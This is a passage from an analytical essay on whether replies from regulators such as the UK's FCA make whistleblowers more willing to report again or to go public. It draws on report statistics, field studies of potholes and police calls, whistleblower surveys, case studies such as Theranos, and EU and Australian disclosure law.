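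The number of reports has risen unevenly. The FCA received 1,153 in 2019/20, before the survey or the letters, which is more than in 2024/25. In *Strengthening trust*, Nicholls (2025), who manages the FCA's whistleblowing team, saw "growing confidence from whistleblowers" in the 596 reports of the first half of 2025, up from 551 a year earlier. The quarterly figures in Brusnahan's *FCA whistleblowing cases rise to more than 300 in Q2 2025* imply that reports fell year on year from 298 to 281 in the first quarter and rose from 253 to 315 in the second. The FCA's *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2025 Q3* gives 405 reports for July to September, against 322 a year earlier. FX News Group's *FCA receives 281 new whistleblowing reports in Q4 2025* shows a drop to 281 in the last quarter, slightly below the 292 of the year before. The latest figure, from the FCA's *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026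 Q2* (2026), is 333 for April to June 2026, up 6 per cent on the year.

Critics of the FCA have interpreted the counts the same way. Priya Dave, a lawyer who used to work at the FCA, called the drop in late 2025 "unsurprising", since only 3 per cent of closed reports in that quarter had led to significant action (MoneyAge's *FCA receives 281 whistleblowing reports in Q4 2025*). People deciding whether to report that quarter could not yet have seen that figure, but they may have known of similar ones. The number of reports rose to 355 in the following quarter.

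Events in 2024 also suggest that report numbers are a poor gauge of trust. That August, a former FCA employee publicly alleged that the FCA's chair had not kept their identity confidential when they blew the whistle, and a second made a similar allegation. The FCA's *Senior independent director review into whistleblowing concerns* found that he had not followed the policy "to the letter" in two complex cases. Yet reports to the FCA rose from 551 in the first half of 2024 to 614 in the second. Workers elsewhere may not have heard of the affair or may have thought it irrelevant to them.

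Private letters also seem unlikely to have produced most of the increase in 2025/26. If about 68 per cent of the people behind the 1,763 cases closed in 2024/25 had left contact details, at most about 1,200 could have received a letter. To account for all 244 additional reports, one in five of them would have had to make a new report within roughly a year. That seems too many, given how rarely most people come across serious wrongdoing. Other people could have heard about the letters through word of mouth or the FCA's publicity, but the FCA has published no evidence of that.

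Several other changes could have increased the number of reports:

- The FCA made its web pages easier to use, which may have brought in people who would previously have given up.
- In June 2025 it announced that it would treat bullying, harassment and discrimination as possible breaches of its conduct rules, with new rules to follow in September 2026. The law firm Stephenson Harwood found that the behaviour and integrity of senior managers was the second most common subject of allegations in early 2026.
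- Employers may have become worse at handling complaints, sending more people to the regulator. Ignored complaints had brought most of the 2022 respondents there.
- The FCA restructured its whistleblowing team and introduced a new case system, which may have changed what it records as a whistleblowing report. The average number of allegations it recorded per report rose from 2.4 to 3.2.

The FCA's count of the businesses it regulates fell from nearly 42,000 in the first annual report to nearly 35,000 in the second, so an increase in the number of firms is not a likely cause. People also do not seem to be resending reports that went unanswered. Duplicates are counted among "other" cases, which made up only 2 per cent of closures in each year, although the FCA may add some repeat messages to an existing file without counting them.

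The FCA could test its claim with data it probably already holds. It could count how many people who received a fuller letter later reported a different matter, then do the same for people whose cases closed before the letters began, allowing both groups the same time to report again. It could also ask first-time reporters whether they knew about the letters and whether they had already complained to their employer. A second survey that repeated the 2022 questions with a larger sample would show whether satisfaction had improved. The survey should separate cases that led to action from those that didn't.

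No such survey appears to have followed. The FCA confirmed in September 2024 that it had not surveyed whistleblowers generally since 2022, and it mentions no new survey in either annual report. In January, the FCA (2026) published someone's request for its evaluation of the changes, or for confirmation that it had never made one. In *Annex B* to its reply, the FCA withheld details of the whistleblowing team's internal processes, partly because firms might use them to get round its supervision.

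### What whistleblowers still cannot find out

The Complaints Commissioner can read the FCA's confidential files but is also bound by section 348. Her 2026 decisions show that some whistleblowers learn little even after an independent review. In March she considered the case of a former employee who had reported a firm in 2023. She was satisfied that the FCA had reviewed the information properly, but agreed that it could not disclose "what action, if any, it took".

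A month earlier, the Complaints Commissioner had dealt with a complaint from a whistleblower who had reported a former employer in October 2022 and offered further evidence. The FCA never asked for that evidence, and later accepted that this was a missed opportunity. The Commissioner still rejected the complaint, because the FCA had considered the allegations alongside information from other sources. When the whistleblower asked exactly what the FCA had reviewed, the Commissioner declined to go through each item. A closure letter listing the evidence that the supervisors used might have revealed sooner that the whistleblower's further evidence was missing.

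Another whistleblower received quick replies with reasons and was still dissatisfied. The FCA acknowledged the report the day after it arrived in June 2025. Eight days later, it explained that it considered the matter an employment dispute, which it could not settle. The whistleblower argued that the report also raised wider concerns about the firm, including discrimination and bullying. The Complaints Commissioner found the FCA's view reasonable. Better feedback would probably not have resolved this disagreement.

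These cases can't show how the new letters work in general, because only people with a grievance go to the Commissioner. Two of the three reports also predate the end of the pilot, and the decisions don't record whether the whistleblowers received a fuller letter. But in her March decision on the 2023 report, the Commissioner wrote that the FCA "does not generally say what action has been taken" on information it receives. That is hard to reconcile with the FCA's description of its letters. She may have been repeating a standard paragraph written before the new letters were introduced, or the letters may describe the FCA's review without revealing what it required the firm to do.

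The Complaints Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) confirms that members of the public have no general right to learn the outcome of reports they make to the FCA. The Commissioner also reports that the FCA treated information from some self-described whistleblowers as ordinary regulatory intelligence. She found no sign that it examined these reports less carefully, but she did not address whether the people who made them receive the same closure letters. *The Financial Conduct Authority's response to the Complaints Commissioner's Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) commits the FCA to looking for further ways to be transparent within its legal obligations. The exceptions to section 348 allow but do not require the FCA to explain more, so a whistleblower who receives a vague letter has little basis for demanding a better one.

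## Is it the reply or the remedy that brings people back?

In one study, people who reported a pothole were more likely to report another problem if somebody repaired the first one and they received a message about it, but the study can't separate the effect of the message from that of the repair. In police trials, victims of theft were often more satisfied when the police explained why they had dropped a case, although the explanation did nothing to recover the property. Those trials measured attitudes, not later reports. The evidence that a good explanation satisfies people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them report again.

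A reply could give a whistleblower some indication of whether the agency is acting, which she usually can't see for herself. It could also help her accept a disappointing decision by explaining how the agency reached it.

### Drawing a conclusion from silence

Suppose the engineer at the brake manufacturer thinks, when she sends her report, that there is an even chance the regulator will act on it. She believes that a regulator that is acting on a report replies within three months 80 per cent of the time, and that one that is doing nothing replies within three months 10 per cent of the time. Three months pass and she hears nothing.

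Suppose the regulator receives 100 reports like hers. It acts on 50 of them and writes to 40 of the people who sent them, so 10 hear nothing. It does not act on the other 50 and writes to 5 of those people, so 45 hear nothing. Of the 55 people who hear nothing, 10 sent a report that the regulator is acting on, or about 18 per cent. If the engineer hears nothing, her estimate of the chance that the regulator is acting on her report should fall from 50 to about 18 per cent, even though she has learned nothing about the brakes or the inspectors.

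| After three months | Chance if the regulator is acting | Chance if it is not | Her new estimate that it is acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has received word | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| She has received nothing | 20% | 90% | 18% |

If the regulator had said at the start that it discloses nothing until a case closes, she would expect silence either way, and her estimate would stay at 50 per cent. The SEC's policy is close to this. Such a policy keeps a reporter from drawing a false conclusion from silence, provided she has read it and believes that staff follow it, but she still learns nothing new while she waits.

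Her conclusion also depends on how often she thinks the regulator writes back, and a first-time whistleblower has little to base that guess on. Suppose regulators that act on a report write within three months in only 20 per cent of cases. The correct estimate after three silent months is then 47 per cent, but the engineer, who expected 80 per cent to write, still lowers hers to 18 per cent. An agency could prevent this mistake by publishing how often and how soon it writes.

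The same arithmetic limits what feedback can do for trust in general. If the regulator acts on half of all reports and everyone expects it to, then after the replies 45 reporters in 100 put the chance of action at 89 per cent and 55 put it at 18, so the average is still 50. The average rises only if people were too pessimistic. If they had expected action on only 20 per cent of reports, it would rise from 20 to about 33 per cent. If they had expected 50 per cent and the regulator acted on 20, it would fall to about 35. Informative replies would therefore raise average trust in an agency that does more than people think and lower it in one that does less.

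### Accepting a disappointing decision

People judge an authority by how fairly it reaches a decision as well as by whether the decision goes their way. Psychologists call this procedural fairness or procedural justice. The idea began with Thibaut and Walker's research on civil disputes in the 1970s, which found that complainants were more likely to consider the system fair if they had taken part in the process. According to McKee (2022), *Testing the effects of delivering procedural justice by reassurance telephone calls*, Tyler later applied the idea to the police. In this theory, people want the authority to listen to them, treat them with respect, decide without bias and act from motives they can trust. An explanation of the decision can show them that the authority has done some of these things.

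Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, pooled the results of 54 independent samples. Explanations had strong effects on how fair people thought their treatment was and on whether they cooperated, withdrew or retaliated. Explanations helped more after an unfavourable outcome than after a favourable one. This finding is encouraging for agencies, since the whistleblowers they most need to reassure are often those whose reports led to nothing.

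Excuses worked better than justifications. A decision-maker gives an excuse when it points to something outside its control, as when a regulator writes that the law gives it no power to inspect a foreign supplier. In a justification, it accepts that the choice was its own and defends it, for instance by writing that it sent its inspectors to more dangerous sites. A regulator can't always choose to give an excuse, because the excuse has to be true. Bobocel and Zdaniuk, who reviewed research on workplace explanations, also discuss potential drawbacks to giving them.

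The two accounts predict different reactions when the regulator writes to the engineer that it will not inspect the plant because the evidence is too thin. If she cares only about whether it acts, the letter lowers her estimate of the chance that it will act on this report from 50 per cent to zero, though she might still expect better of it next time if the letter showed that somebody had read her evidence closely. If she also cares about fair treatment, the letter could make her more willing to report again despite the bad news. Studies of people who receive a reply but no remedy are therefore the most useful.

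### Potholes in Britain and Boston

Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto (2017), in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, used data on actual repeat reports, which is rare in this field. The data came from FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards reports of potholes, broken street lights and graffiti to the local council. It covered 399,364 reports from 154,957 people, at least half of whom had reported only once.

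A simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of a repair. Among people whose first problem was recorded as fixed, 24.1 per cent sent a second report, against 13.6 per cent of the rest. But reporters themselves had marked about 80 per cent of all recorded repairs, and people who return to the website to do that are already keener than most. Sjoberg and colleagues therefore excluded everyone who had marked their own first problem as fixed. They compared people whose problem was marked as fixed by the council or another user within 35 days with people whose problem had no such entry, counting only second reports sent between day 35 and the end of the first year. They adjusted for the council, the date, the type of problem and whether the person had attached a photograph, which they took as a sign of keenness.

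After these steps, they estimated that 18.2 per cent of people would report again if somebody fixed their first problem, and 11.6 per cent if nobody did. That is a difference of about six and a half percentage points, or a relative increase of 57 per cent. The difference stayed at around six points when they moved the cut-off anywhere between 15 and 60 days. They also counted all the reports each person sent in that period. They describe this longer-term effect as small and less important than a person's general keenness, but in their table of results the repair's coefficient is larger than the photograph's and implies roughly twice as many later reports.

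The study did not test a reply without a repair. The site emails reporters when the council or another user marks their problem as fixed, so the people in the successful group had both a recorded repair and a message about it. In the other group, some potholes were still there and the council had filled others without anybody recording it. Sjoberg and colleagues could not check whether any of the repairs were real and do not claim to have measured a causal effect. People who write clear reports may get faster repairs and also be more likely to write again, and a photograph is only a partial sign of a clear report.

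A Boston study, *Surfacing the Submerged State* (Buell, Porter and Norton, 2017), comes closer to isolating the effect of the reply. It used two years of data from a city app for similar requests. When the city had dealt with a request, the app marked it as closed and described what had been done. From September 2014, work crews could add a photograph of the finished job or of the people who did it, and some did. Users with and without a photograph therefore all knew their request had been closed, but those with one could see more of the work.

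Buell and colleagues compared each user's requests before and after the first photograph, allowing for changes that affected everyone. In the published version, Buell, Porter and Norton (2021) report that users who received photographs made 60 per cent more requests over the following 13 months, and in 38 per cent more categories. The city did not choose the recipients at random. The extra requests were most numerous in the first month, and some of those may have been part of a burst of reporting already under way, since only people who had recently made a request could receive a photograph.

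The effect was largest among users who had already found the city at least moderately responsive. The coefficients in the 2017 paper imply that, after the first month, photographs were associated with more requests only when the city had closed at least about 60 per cent of the user's requests. That threshold is rough, because the same formula gives absurd results for people with very few closed requests. Still, the result suggests that a better message adds to a record of action but does not make up for the lack of one.

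The Boston team also tested the effect of bad news by randomly assigning 125 residents to see one of three versions of a website about service requests. The first gave only totals, the second also mapped recently opened and recently closed requests, and the third added the city's large backlog of unresolved requests. Residents who saw the map without the backlog trusted the government more than those who saw only totals. Those who also saw the backlog trusted it neither more nor less than the totals group. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of trust.

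Replies seem to have mattered in both ways in Boston. In a further study, Buell and colleagues traced the gain in trust and engagement partly to people believing that the government was making an effort, and partly to their believing that contacting it had an impact. The engineer loses the second belief after three months of silence.

How far this applies to whistleblowers depends on how much effort and risk reporting involves for them. Sjoberg and colleagues describe the decision to report as R = P × B − C, where R is the reward from reporting, P the probability that the report has an impact, B the benefit if it does, and C the cost in time and effort. If the engineer puts the benefit of safe brakes at 10 on an arbitrary scale, and C, including the risk to her job, at 3, then a probability of 50 per cent gives a reward of 2, and she reports. If she expects the regulator to treat her next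 report as it seems to have treated this one, the probability is 18 per cent, the reward is −1.2, and she keeps quiet. For somebody who spends three minutes reporting a pothole, C is so close to zero that even 18 per cent would be enough.

By this reasoning, silence should deter whistleblowers more than it deters pothole reporters. But if the engineer put the cost at 12, no reply could persuade her, even one that made her certain the regulator would act. The formula also leaves out people who report because they think it is their duty. A pothole reporter also differs from a whistleblower because she can see from the pavement whether the council has done the work, and she will soon pass another pothole. Even on FixMyStreet, more than four in five people whose first report succeeded did not send another within the year, so a similar study of whistleblowers would need very many cases to detect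 any effect.

### Phone calls about dropped cases

Police forces close many minor cases without a full investigation, so researchers can study replies when there is no remedy. McKee's trial in London covered people who had reported the theft of a vehicle or something inside it, and whose cases the police had closed after initial enquiries. Everyone received a standard letter with a reference number and advice. Those with an even-numbered crime report were also due a phone call, in which an officer or member of staff expressed sympathy, explained why the case would go no further and offered advice on prevention.

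In a survey afterwards, 62 per cent of the group assigned a call were satisfied with the service, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The benefit went mostly to people who had reported online and had probably not spoken to anyone. Their satisfaction rose by 51 percentage points, compared with 12 points for people who had reported by phone. The calls also seem to have improved opinions of the police. Among online reporters, 36 per cent of those assigned a call said their view of the force had improved, compared with 8 per cent of those who got only the letter.

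Only about 7 per cent of each group completed the survey. The callers had encouraged people to fill it in and checked their email addresses, but nobody did this for the comparison group. Respondents in the two groups were similar in age, sex and ethnicity, but people who were grateful for the call may still have been more likely to answer. The size of the gain is therefore less certain than it would normally be with random assignment.

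While making the roughly 2,700 calls, the police team also realised that the force should have investigated 46 of the cases after all. These cases are too few to account for the overall result, but they show that having to explain a decision can lead staff to reconsider it.

Calls had less effect in other trials. *How Should the Police Let Victims Down?*, by Clark, Ariel and Harinam, describes an earlier, smaller trial in part of London. According to McKee, the calls in that trial made victims of cycle theft more satisfied but had little effect on victims of vehicle crime. In *Victims' satisfaction with police communication strategies in discontinued cases*, Buchnik, Ariel and Itskovich (2024) studied people in southern Israel who had reported crimes online and whose cases the police had closed. The researchers randomly assigned some of these people to receive a call based on principles of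 procedural fairness. The call made no significant difference to satisfaction, trust, sense of security or opinion of the police.

Earlier contact may explain the different results. Buchnik and colleagues found that victims whom an investigator had already called were more satisfied than those who had heard nothing, and that the extra call added nothing further. McKee likewise thought that his phone reporters gained less from another conversation because they had already talked to somebody. If that is right, a single proper conversation brings most of the benefit. The Israeli comparison with people who heard nothing is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because the researchers made it afterwards and investigators may have phoned the victims whose cases looked more promising.

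It is also unclear how well explanations work when more is at stake. McKee's calls helped people whose vehicle had been stolen less than those who had lost something from inside one, and among people who reported by phone, the gain for stolen vehicles was small enough that it could be due to chance. He suspected that people with a larger loss care more about the outcome, but owners of stolen vehicles were also more likely to have had a call already, which may explain the difference. Shaw and colleagues' finding that explanations help most after bad outcomes suggests the opposite. An engineer who fears a train crash has more at stake than either group of theft victims, and neither finding shows how she would respond to a polite refusal.

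These trials separate reply from remedy better than the studies of potholes do, because the police dropped the case in both groups. They do not separate the effect of explaining the decision from the effects of the sympathy, the advice or the phone call itself. McKee, Ariel and Harinam add in *Mind the Police Dissatisfaction Gap*, the journal article on the London trial, that satisfaction rose more among minority victims. All these results concern what people said about the police, not whether they reported the next crime. In Israel, trust did not rise even among the victims an investigator had phoned, so satisfaction with a reply may be a poor guide to whether somebody would rely on the agency again.

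A theft victim also wants something for herself and usually risks little by asking for it, while a whistleblower often reports harm to other people and risks her job by doing so. Because of that risk, the whistleblower might value an explanation more, or she might feel that an explanation is not enough.

### Incident reports in hospitals and aviation

Nurses and doctors report errors and near misses at their own workplace, which makes them closer to whistleblowers than motorists are. They too complain that they hear nothing back. In interviews for *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a South African nurse said there was "no point in me reporting something" without feedback, and a doctor said that staff don't know whether their reports "yield any benefit". The doctor is describing the same problem of inference that the engineer faces.

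Hospitals that try to increase reporting usually change several things at once. An emergency department introduced its own reporting tool as part of a wider quality programme, and the number of incidents physicians reported rose from 81 in 2009 to 561 in 2012, according to *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors*. An easier form, a push from management and visible improvements could each have contributed, so the increase does not measure the effect of feedback.

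*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious programme at a large hospital in Los Angeles. Nurses on a ward help to choose one medication problem to focus on, learn to write more useful reports and submit them for a set period. The team investigates the causes, draws up a plan to reduce the problem and tells the nurses about both. Pilots on three wards showed that the programme was practical and that nurses liked it. A trial that randomly assigns 20 wards to the programme or to normal practice will give stronger evidence on whether it works. However, the trial will not show the effect of feedback alone, because the wards that receive feedback also receive training, reminders and a plan to fix the problem.

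Seferian and colleagues note that incident reporting has long succeeded in aviation, shipping, railways and the nuclear and chemical industries, where systematic investigation, prompt action and feedback to front-line staff are goals. Pilots and engineers in such a system get the reply and the remedy together, so its success also doesn't show which of the two keeps them reporting.

Routine incident reports are also a poor model for accusations of serious wrongdoing. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* compares voluntary reports within hospitals with compulsory reports to a national body, and cites earlier research suggesting that better feedback may increase voluntary reporting. Most voluntary reports concern minor events with little risk of a lawsuit, and a new manual or a case study can make reporters feel that reporting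 was worthwhile. The national body deals with deaths, where the risk of a lawsuit is high and reporters may not be able to expect such a positive response. A whistleblower's report usually resembles those cases more than it does a near miss on a ward.

### Empty replies

A reply is empty if the reporter can't learn from it whether the agency acted or why. Such updates did not reassure most whistleblowers in the FCA's 2022 survey. A bare acknowledgement still has some use, because it shows that the report wasn't lost. Further empty replies give the reporter no new information unless she has reason to think that agencies rarely write when they aren't acting.

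An empty reply could leave the engineer more doubtful than silence would. In this example, she again starts by putting the chance that the regulator is acting at 50 per cent. She believes that an active regulator usually gives some detail, while an inactive one usually sends a stock letter to keep people quiet. With the invented numbers below, silence leaves her estimate unchanged, but a stock letter lowers it to 20 per cent.

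| What arrives within three months | Chance if the regulator is acting | Chance if it is not | Her new estimate that it is acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter with details | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| A stock letter | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 50% |

This harm is possible in theory, but none of the trials measured it. The nearest evidence is the Israeli comparison, in which victims who received only a letter from the police were no more satisfied than those who heard nothing. A letter can contain good reasons, so this was not strictly a test of empty replies, and the police did not choose at random who got one. In London everybody received the standard letter, so McKee's trial can't show whether it was better than no reply. On this limited evidence, an empty reply most likely has no effect, and there is no sign that it makes people more willing to report again.

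Being open about inaction seems less risky than agencies might fear. Boston residents who saw the city's backlog trusted the city no less than those who saw only totals, and many of the London victims who learned by phone that the police would do nothing more were satisfied with the service. Neither group had risked a job to make a report, but both results support telling a whistleblower plainly that the agency has closed her case, and why, rather than sending her a vague letter.

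## When do unanswered whistleblowers turn to someone else or go public?

Most whistleblowers never go to the press, even when they believe nobody has acted on their report. They are more likely to drop the matter or try another official channel. In a large Australian survey, about 1 per cent of people who had reported wrongdoing had ever taken it to a journalist, a media organisation or a public website. Famous cases make the link between inaction and going public look much stronger than it is, because people who keep quiet after an unanswered report rarely attract public attention.

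### What callers to a British advice line did next

Vandekerckhove and James traced up to four attempts to raise a concern by each of 868 callers to Public Concern at Work's advice line. All the callers had raised their concern at least once, and more than half had raised it again. In the table, "others outside" means trade unions, the police, members of parliament, non-governmental organisations and the media.

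| Attempt | Callers | Inside the employer | Regulator | Others outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 777 (90%) | 31 (4%) | 60 (7%) |
| Second | 483 | 350 (72%) | 54 (11%) | 79 (16%) |
| Third | 141 | 84 (60%) | 29 (21%) | 28 (20%) |
| Fourth | 22 | 10 (45%) | 4 (18%) | 8 (36%) |

The share of callers who went outside their employer rose from about a tenth at the first attempt to raise a concern to more than half at the fourth, but only 22 people made a fourth attempt. Very few went to the media. Four callers did so at their first attempt, according to Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich's *Whistleblowing*. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) analysed the same callers in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* and found that two people, or 0.4 per cent of those who made a second attempt, went to the media at that stage.

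Callers also had a better opinion of regulators than the original figures suggest. For the first three attempts, Vandekerckhove and James put the share of reports to a regulator on which nothing was done at 65, 59 and 55 per cent. Vandekerckhove and Phillips, who left out callers whose notes recorded no outcome, put it at 42, 31 and 28 per cent. Vandekerckhove and James appear to have counted those callers under "nothing is done", since adding them back reproduces the earlier figures exactly.

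| Attempt that went to a regulator | Caller said nothing was done | No outcome in the notes | "Nothing is done" in the 2013 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (31 callers) | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Second (54 callers) | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| Third (29 callers) | 5 | 11 | 16 |

Over the three attempts, the notes record an outcome for 69 of the 114 approaches to a regulator. In 23 of the 69, or a third, callers believed that nothing was being done. In 39, they knew of an investigation and had confidence in it. If a regulator was investigating without telling the caller, her case could be in either of the middle columns, depending on whether she told the adviser that nothing had happened or just had no news.

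Callers were less likely to try again after going to a regulator. Of those who went to one first, 42 per cent later raised the concern with somebody else or tried again, compared with 56 per cent of all callers. After a second attempt, the figures were 11 and 29 per cent. After a third, they were 21 and 16 per cent, but the 21 per cent is only six people. Only the gap after the second attempt is clearly too wide to be due to chance.

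Some people may have stopped because they were waiting for the result of the regulator's investigation. Others may not have known whom else to tell. Neither analysis compares callers who thought the regulator had done nothing with those who knew of an investigation, which would be the best test of whether a lack of news makes people take their concerns elsewhere.

After reporting to a regulator, whistleblowers made 25 further approaches, either to somebody new or to a previous recipient. Thirteen were to the employer, including eight through a grievance procedure, which employees normally use to complain about their own treatment. Seven were to another outside body, two to a regulator, one to a union and two to the media. Vandekerckhove and James suggest that the grievances were a response to reprisals at work. The media received two of these 25 approaches, compared with two of all 484 second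 attempts, so dissatisfaction with a regulator may make the press more attractive. But the numbers are tiny, and the same people may be in both counts.

The number who eventually went public was probably higher than these figures show, because many of the cases were still running and some callers may have gone to the press later. Most callers did not ring back to say how their cases ended, and Public Concern at Work learned the final outcome in only 62 of the 1,000 cases in the wider sample. However, the advisers helped callers stay within the British law that protects whistleblowers, which may have steered some of them away from the press.

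### Surveys in Norway and Australia

Skivenes and Trygstad (2010), in *When Whistle-blowing works*, studied people in the Norwegian public sector who reported the same problem more than once. They call an employee a "strong" whistleblower if she reports again after those able to act have offered no improvement, explanation or clarification. According to Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 36 per cent were strong whistleblowers, and 29 per cent raised the concern four times.

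This definition allows that an explanation could settle the matter even if nothing improves. But it can't be used to test this, because it excludes employees who receive a full explanation and report again anyway. The 36 per cent also isn't the chance that an unanswered employee will persist. Calculating that would require knowing how many employees received no answer and gave up. In Norway, persistence often meant finding another recipient at work. Skivenes and Trygstad found that employees in contact with a union were more likely to take a concern beyond their line managers while keeping it inside the organisation.

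Australian surveys give a better idea of how often people contact journalists. In *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, Donkin, Smith and Brown (2008) used one survey of employees at 118 public agencies and another of people in 15 agencies who tended to have more complicated experiences of reporting. The 2019 report *Clean as a whistle* describes a later survey that included private companies.

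| Survey and year of publication | Whistleblowers | Ever reported outside the employer | Ever told a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public employees, 2008 | about 850 | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| More complicated public cases, 2008 | about 140 | 37.7% | 6.3% |
| Public and private sectors, 2019 | about 4,300 | 28% | 1%, including public websites |

The 0.7 per cent of people in the first survey who went to journalists were only about six people, and journalists were on average the ninth recipient they approached. Between two-fifths and half of the whistleblowers in the two earlier surveys stopped after their first report or set of reports, either because somebody resolved the matter or because they dropped it. These surveys may understate public disclosure because they didn't reach people who had left their agencies, some of whom may have lost their jobs after going to the press. The later survey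 reduces this problem by including reports people made at a previous employer, and it still found only 37 people who had gone to the media or a public website.

In the later survey, 72 per cent had used only internal channels, including many who went no further even though nobody had dealt with the wrongdoing or they had suffered for reporting it. Only 16 per cent had ever gone to an outside regulator. Griffith University's *World's largest whistleblowing project throws weight behind reforms* (2019) quotes Professor A. J. Brown describing this as "far less external disclosure than we actually want or need". This suggests that the more common danger of an unanswered report is that the problem stays inside the organisation, rather than reaching a newspaper.

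### Why famous cases look different

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) drew its cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and the most common settings were intelligence and energy. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside their organisation, and at least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider. Outsiders include public authorities as well as journalists, so the 83 per cent does not measure how many went public.

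Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous cases and whistleblowers who succeeded. They argue that it still reflects some features of whistleblowing in general, partly because Vandekerckhove and Phillips also found whistleblowers shifting towards outside recipients. However, half of the famous whistleblowers first reported outside their organisation, compared with about a tenth of the advice-line callers and at most 3 per cent of the whistleblowers in the larger of the two surveys that Donkin, Smith and Brown used.

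Famous whistleblowers also reported more retaliation. Between 57 and 67 per cent of those in Beri and Baker's sample suffered it. In Norwegian studies, 12 to 25 per cent experienced sanctions, according to Fafo's *Whistleblowing in Norwegian working life 2018*. Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission (2007) reported that 22 per cent in the Australian study of public employees felt managers or co-workers had treated them badly. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

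A list of famous cases can suggest an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose 10,000 people report wrongdoing, of whom 6,000 hear nothing and 4,000 receive a reply, and 1 per cent of each group go to a newspaper. Hearing nothing makes no difference to the chance that someone goes public, but the papers have 60 stories about people who heard nothing and 40 about people who received a reply. Someone who reads only these stories may conclude that hearing nothing drove people to the press, because the other 5,940 people who heard nothing don't appear in them. If editors also prefer stories about agencies that ignored a warning, the apparent link becomes stronger.

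Individual cases can show what a whistleblower knew when she decided to go public, but not how often a lack of feedback leads to public disclosure.

### A financial adviser, a surveillance programme and a blood test

In October 2008, Jeff Morris and two colleagues at Commonwealth Financial Planning, part of one of Australia's largest banks, sent an anonymous warning to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services. They wrote that an adviser had badly mishandled clients' savings and that managers were hiding it. For 16 months they saw no sign that ASIC had acted. In February 2010 they went to ASIC's office to press their case, and the next month ASIC demanded client files from the firm.

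ASIC banned the adviser in 2011, and later that year the firm gave it a legally enforceable undertaking to improve its practices. Morris's account appeared in the newspapers in June 2013. A year later, a Senate committee reported that ASIC had been too slow and had trusted the bank too much. ASIC said it had already raised concerns about the firm's compliance before the warning arrived and was following the firm's efforts to improve. It accepted that it should have moved faster and communicated better with the whistleblowers.

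In this case, the lack of feedback clearly sent the three whistleblowers back to ASIC first, rather than to a journalist. By the time Morris went public, more than three years after that meeting, he knew that ASIC had acted, but he was still unhappy with how long it had taken and with how the bank was treating its clients. A prompt update in 2008 or 2009 might have made the meeting unnecessary, but it would not have settled the later disagreement about whether ASIC had done enough.

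In Thomas Drake's case, an agency did investigate. In September 2002, three former employees of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. They argued that the NSA was wasting money on a surveillance programme called Trailblazer when it had a cheaper alternative. Drake, a senior NSA official, didn't sign the complaint, but he gave the auditors information. The inspector general's audit, completed in December 2004, supported much of the criticism. It was classified, and the public didn't see it until 2011, when a heavily redacted version was released.

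Drake began communicating with a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun* about a year after the audit. He has said that he had already taken his concerns to his superiors and to Congress, and that he was also worried about surveillance without warrants. The inspector general's office had investigated for two years and reported what it found, but it could only recommend changes to the NSA. Drake had helped the auditors, so he knew that the complaint was being investigated. Better feedback might have told him more about what would follow, but his main objection was that the official channels had not changed what the NSA was doing. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. A year later they dropped those charges, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

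At Theranos, an American company that claimed to run many tests on a few drops of blood, contact with the press came before the most important report to a regulator. Tyler Shultz, an employee, wrote to New York State's health department under a false name in March 2014 to ask about how the company checked the accuracy of its tests. An official replied that the practice he described would break the rules. Shultz complained to the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, in April, received a hostile answer from her deputy and resigned. In 2015 he became a source for John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*.

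Erika Cheung, a former colleague who later testified at Holmes's fraud trial, also spoke to Carreyrou in 2015. She wrote to the federal regulator of laboratories that September, after the company's lawyers had threatened to sue her. Inspectors visited later that month, and the newspaper published its first article in October. In January 2016 the regulator told Theranos that problems at its laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. The company's behaviour and the danger to patients are more convincing explanations for why Cheung and Shultz talked to a journalist than a lack of response from regulators. Cheung did so before she wrote to the federal regulator, so its silence can't explain her decision. Shultz had received a clear answer from the state, which strengthened his belief that something was wrong.

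### Laws that permit disclosure after a wait

A whistleblower who goes to a journalist can lose her legal protection. Some laws restore it if an official channel has had enough time to act. Article 15 of the EU Directive protects someone who goes public after reporting to an authority, whether or not she told her employer first, if nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed for feedback. An authority has three months, or six in justified cases.

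The law lets her go public without waiting for a reply if she reasonably believes that the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger. She can also do so if she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

The waiting rule depends on whether the authority acted, even if it didn't tell the whistleblower. Suppose the transport regulator inspects the brake plant within three months but doesn't inform the engineer. She assumes it has done nothing and gives the test results to a newspaper. Under the rule's wording, she might then have no protection, because the regulator had acted. A short letter about the inspection would let her avoid this mistake. The Directive separately requires feedback, but failing to give it would not by itself prove that the regulator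 had taken no appropriate action.

Australia's Corporations Act, which covers companies, gives more weight to what the whistleblower can know. As *Clean as a whistle* described the rules in 2019, the Act protects a disclosure to a journalist or member of parliament if the whistleblower has already reported to ASIC, to the banking regulator or to another regulator that the law names, and if:

- at least 90 days have passed;
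- she has no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone is acting or has acted;
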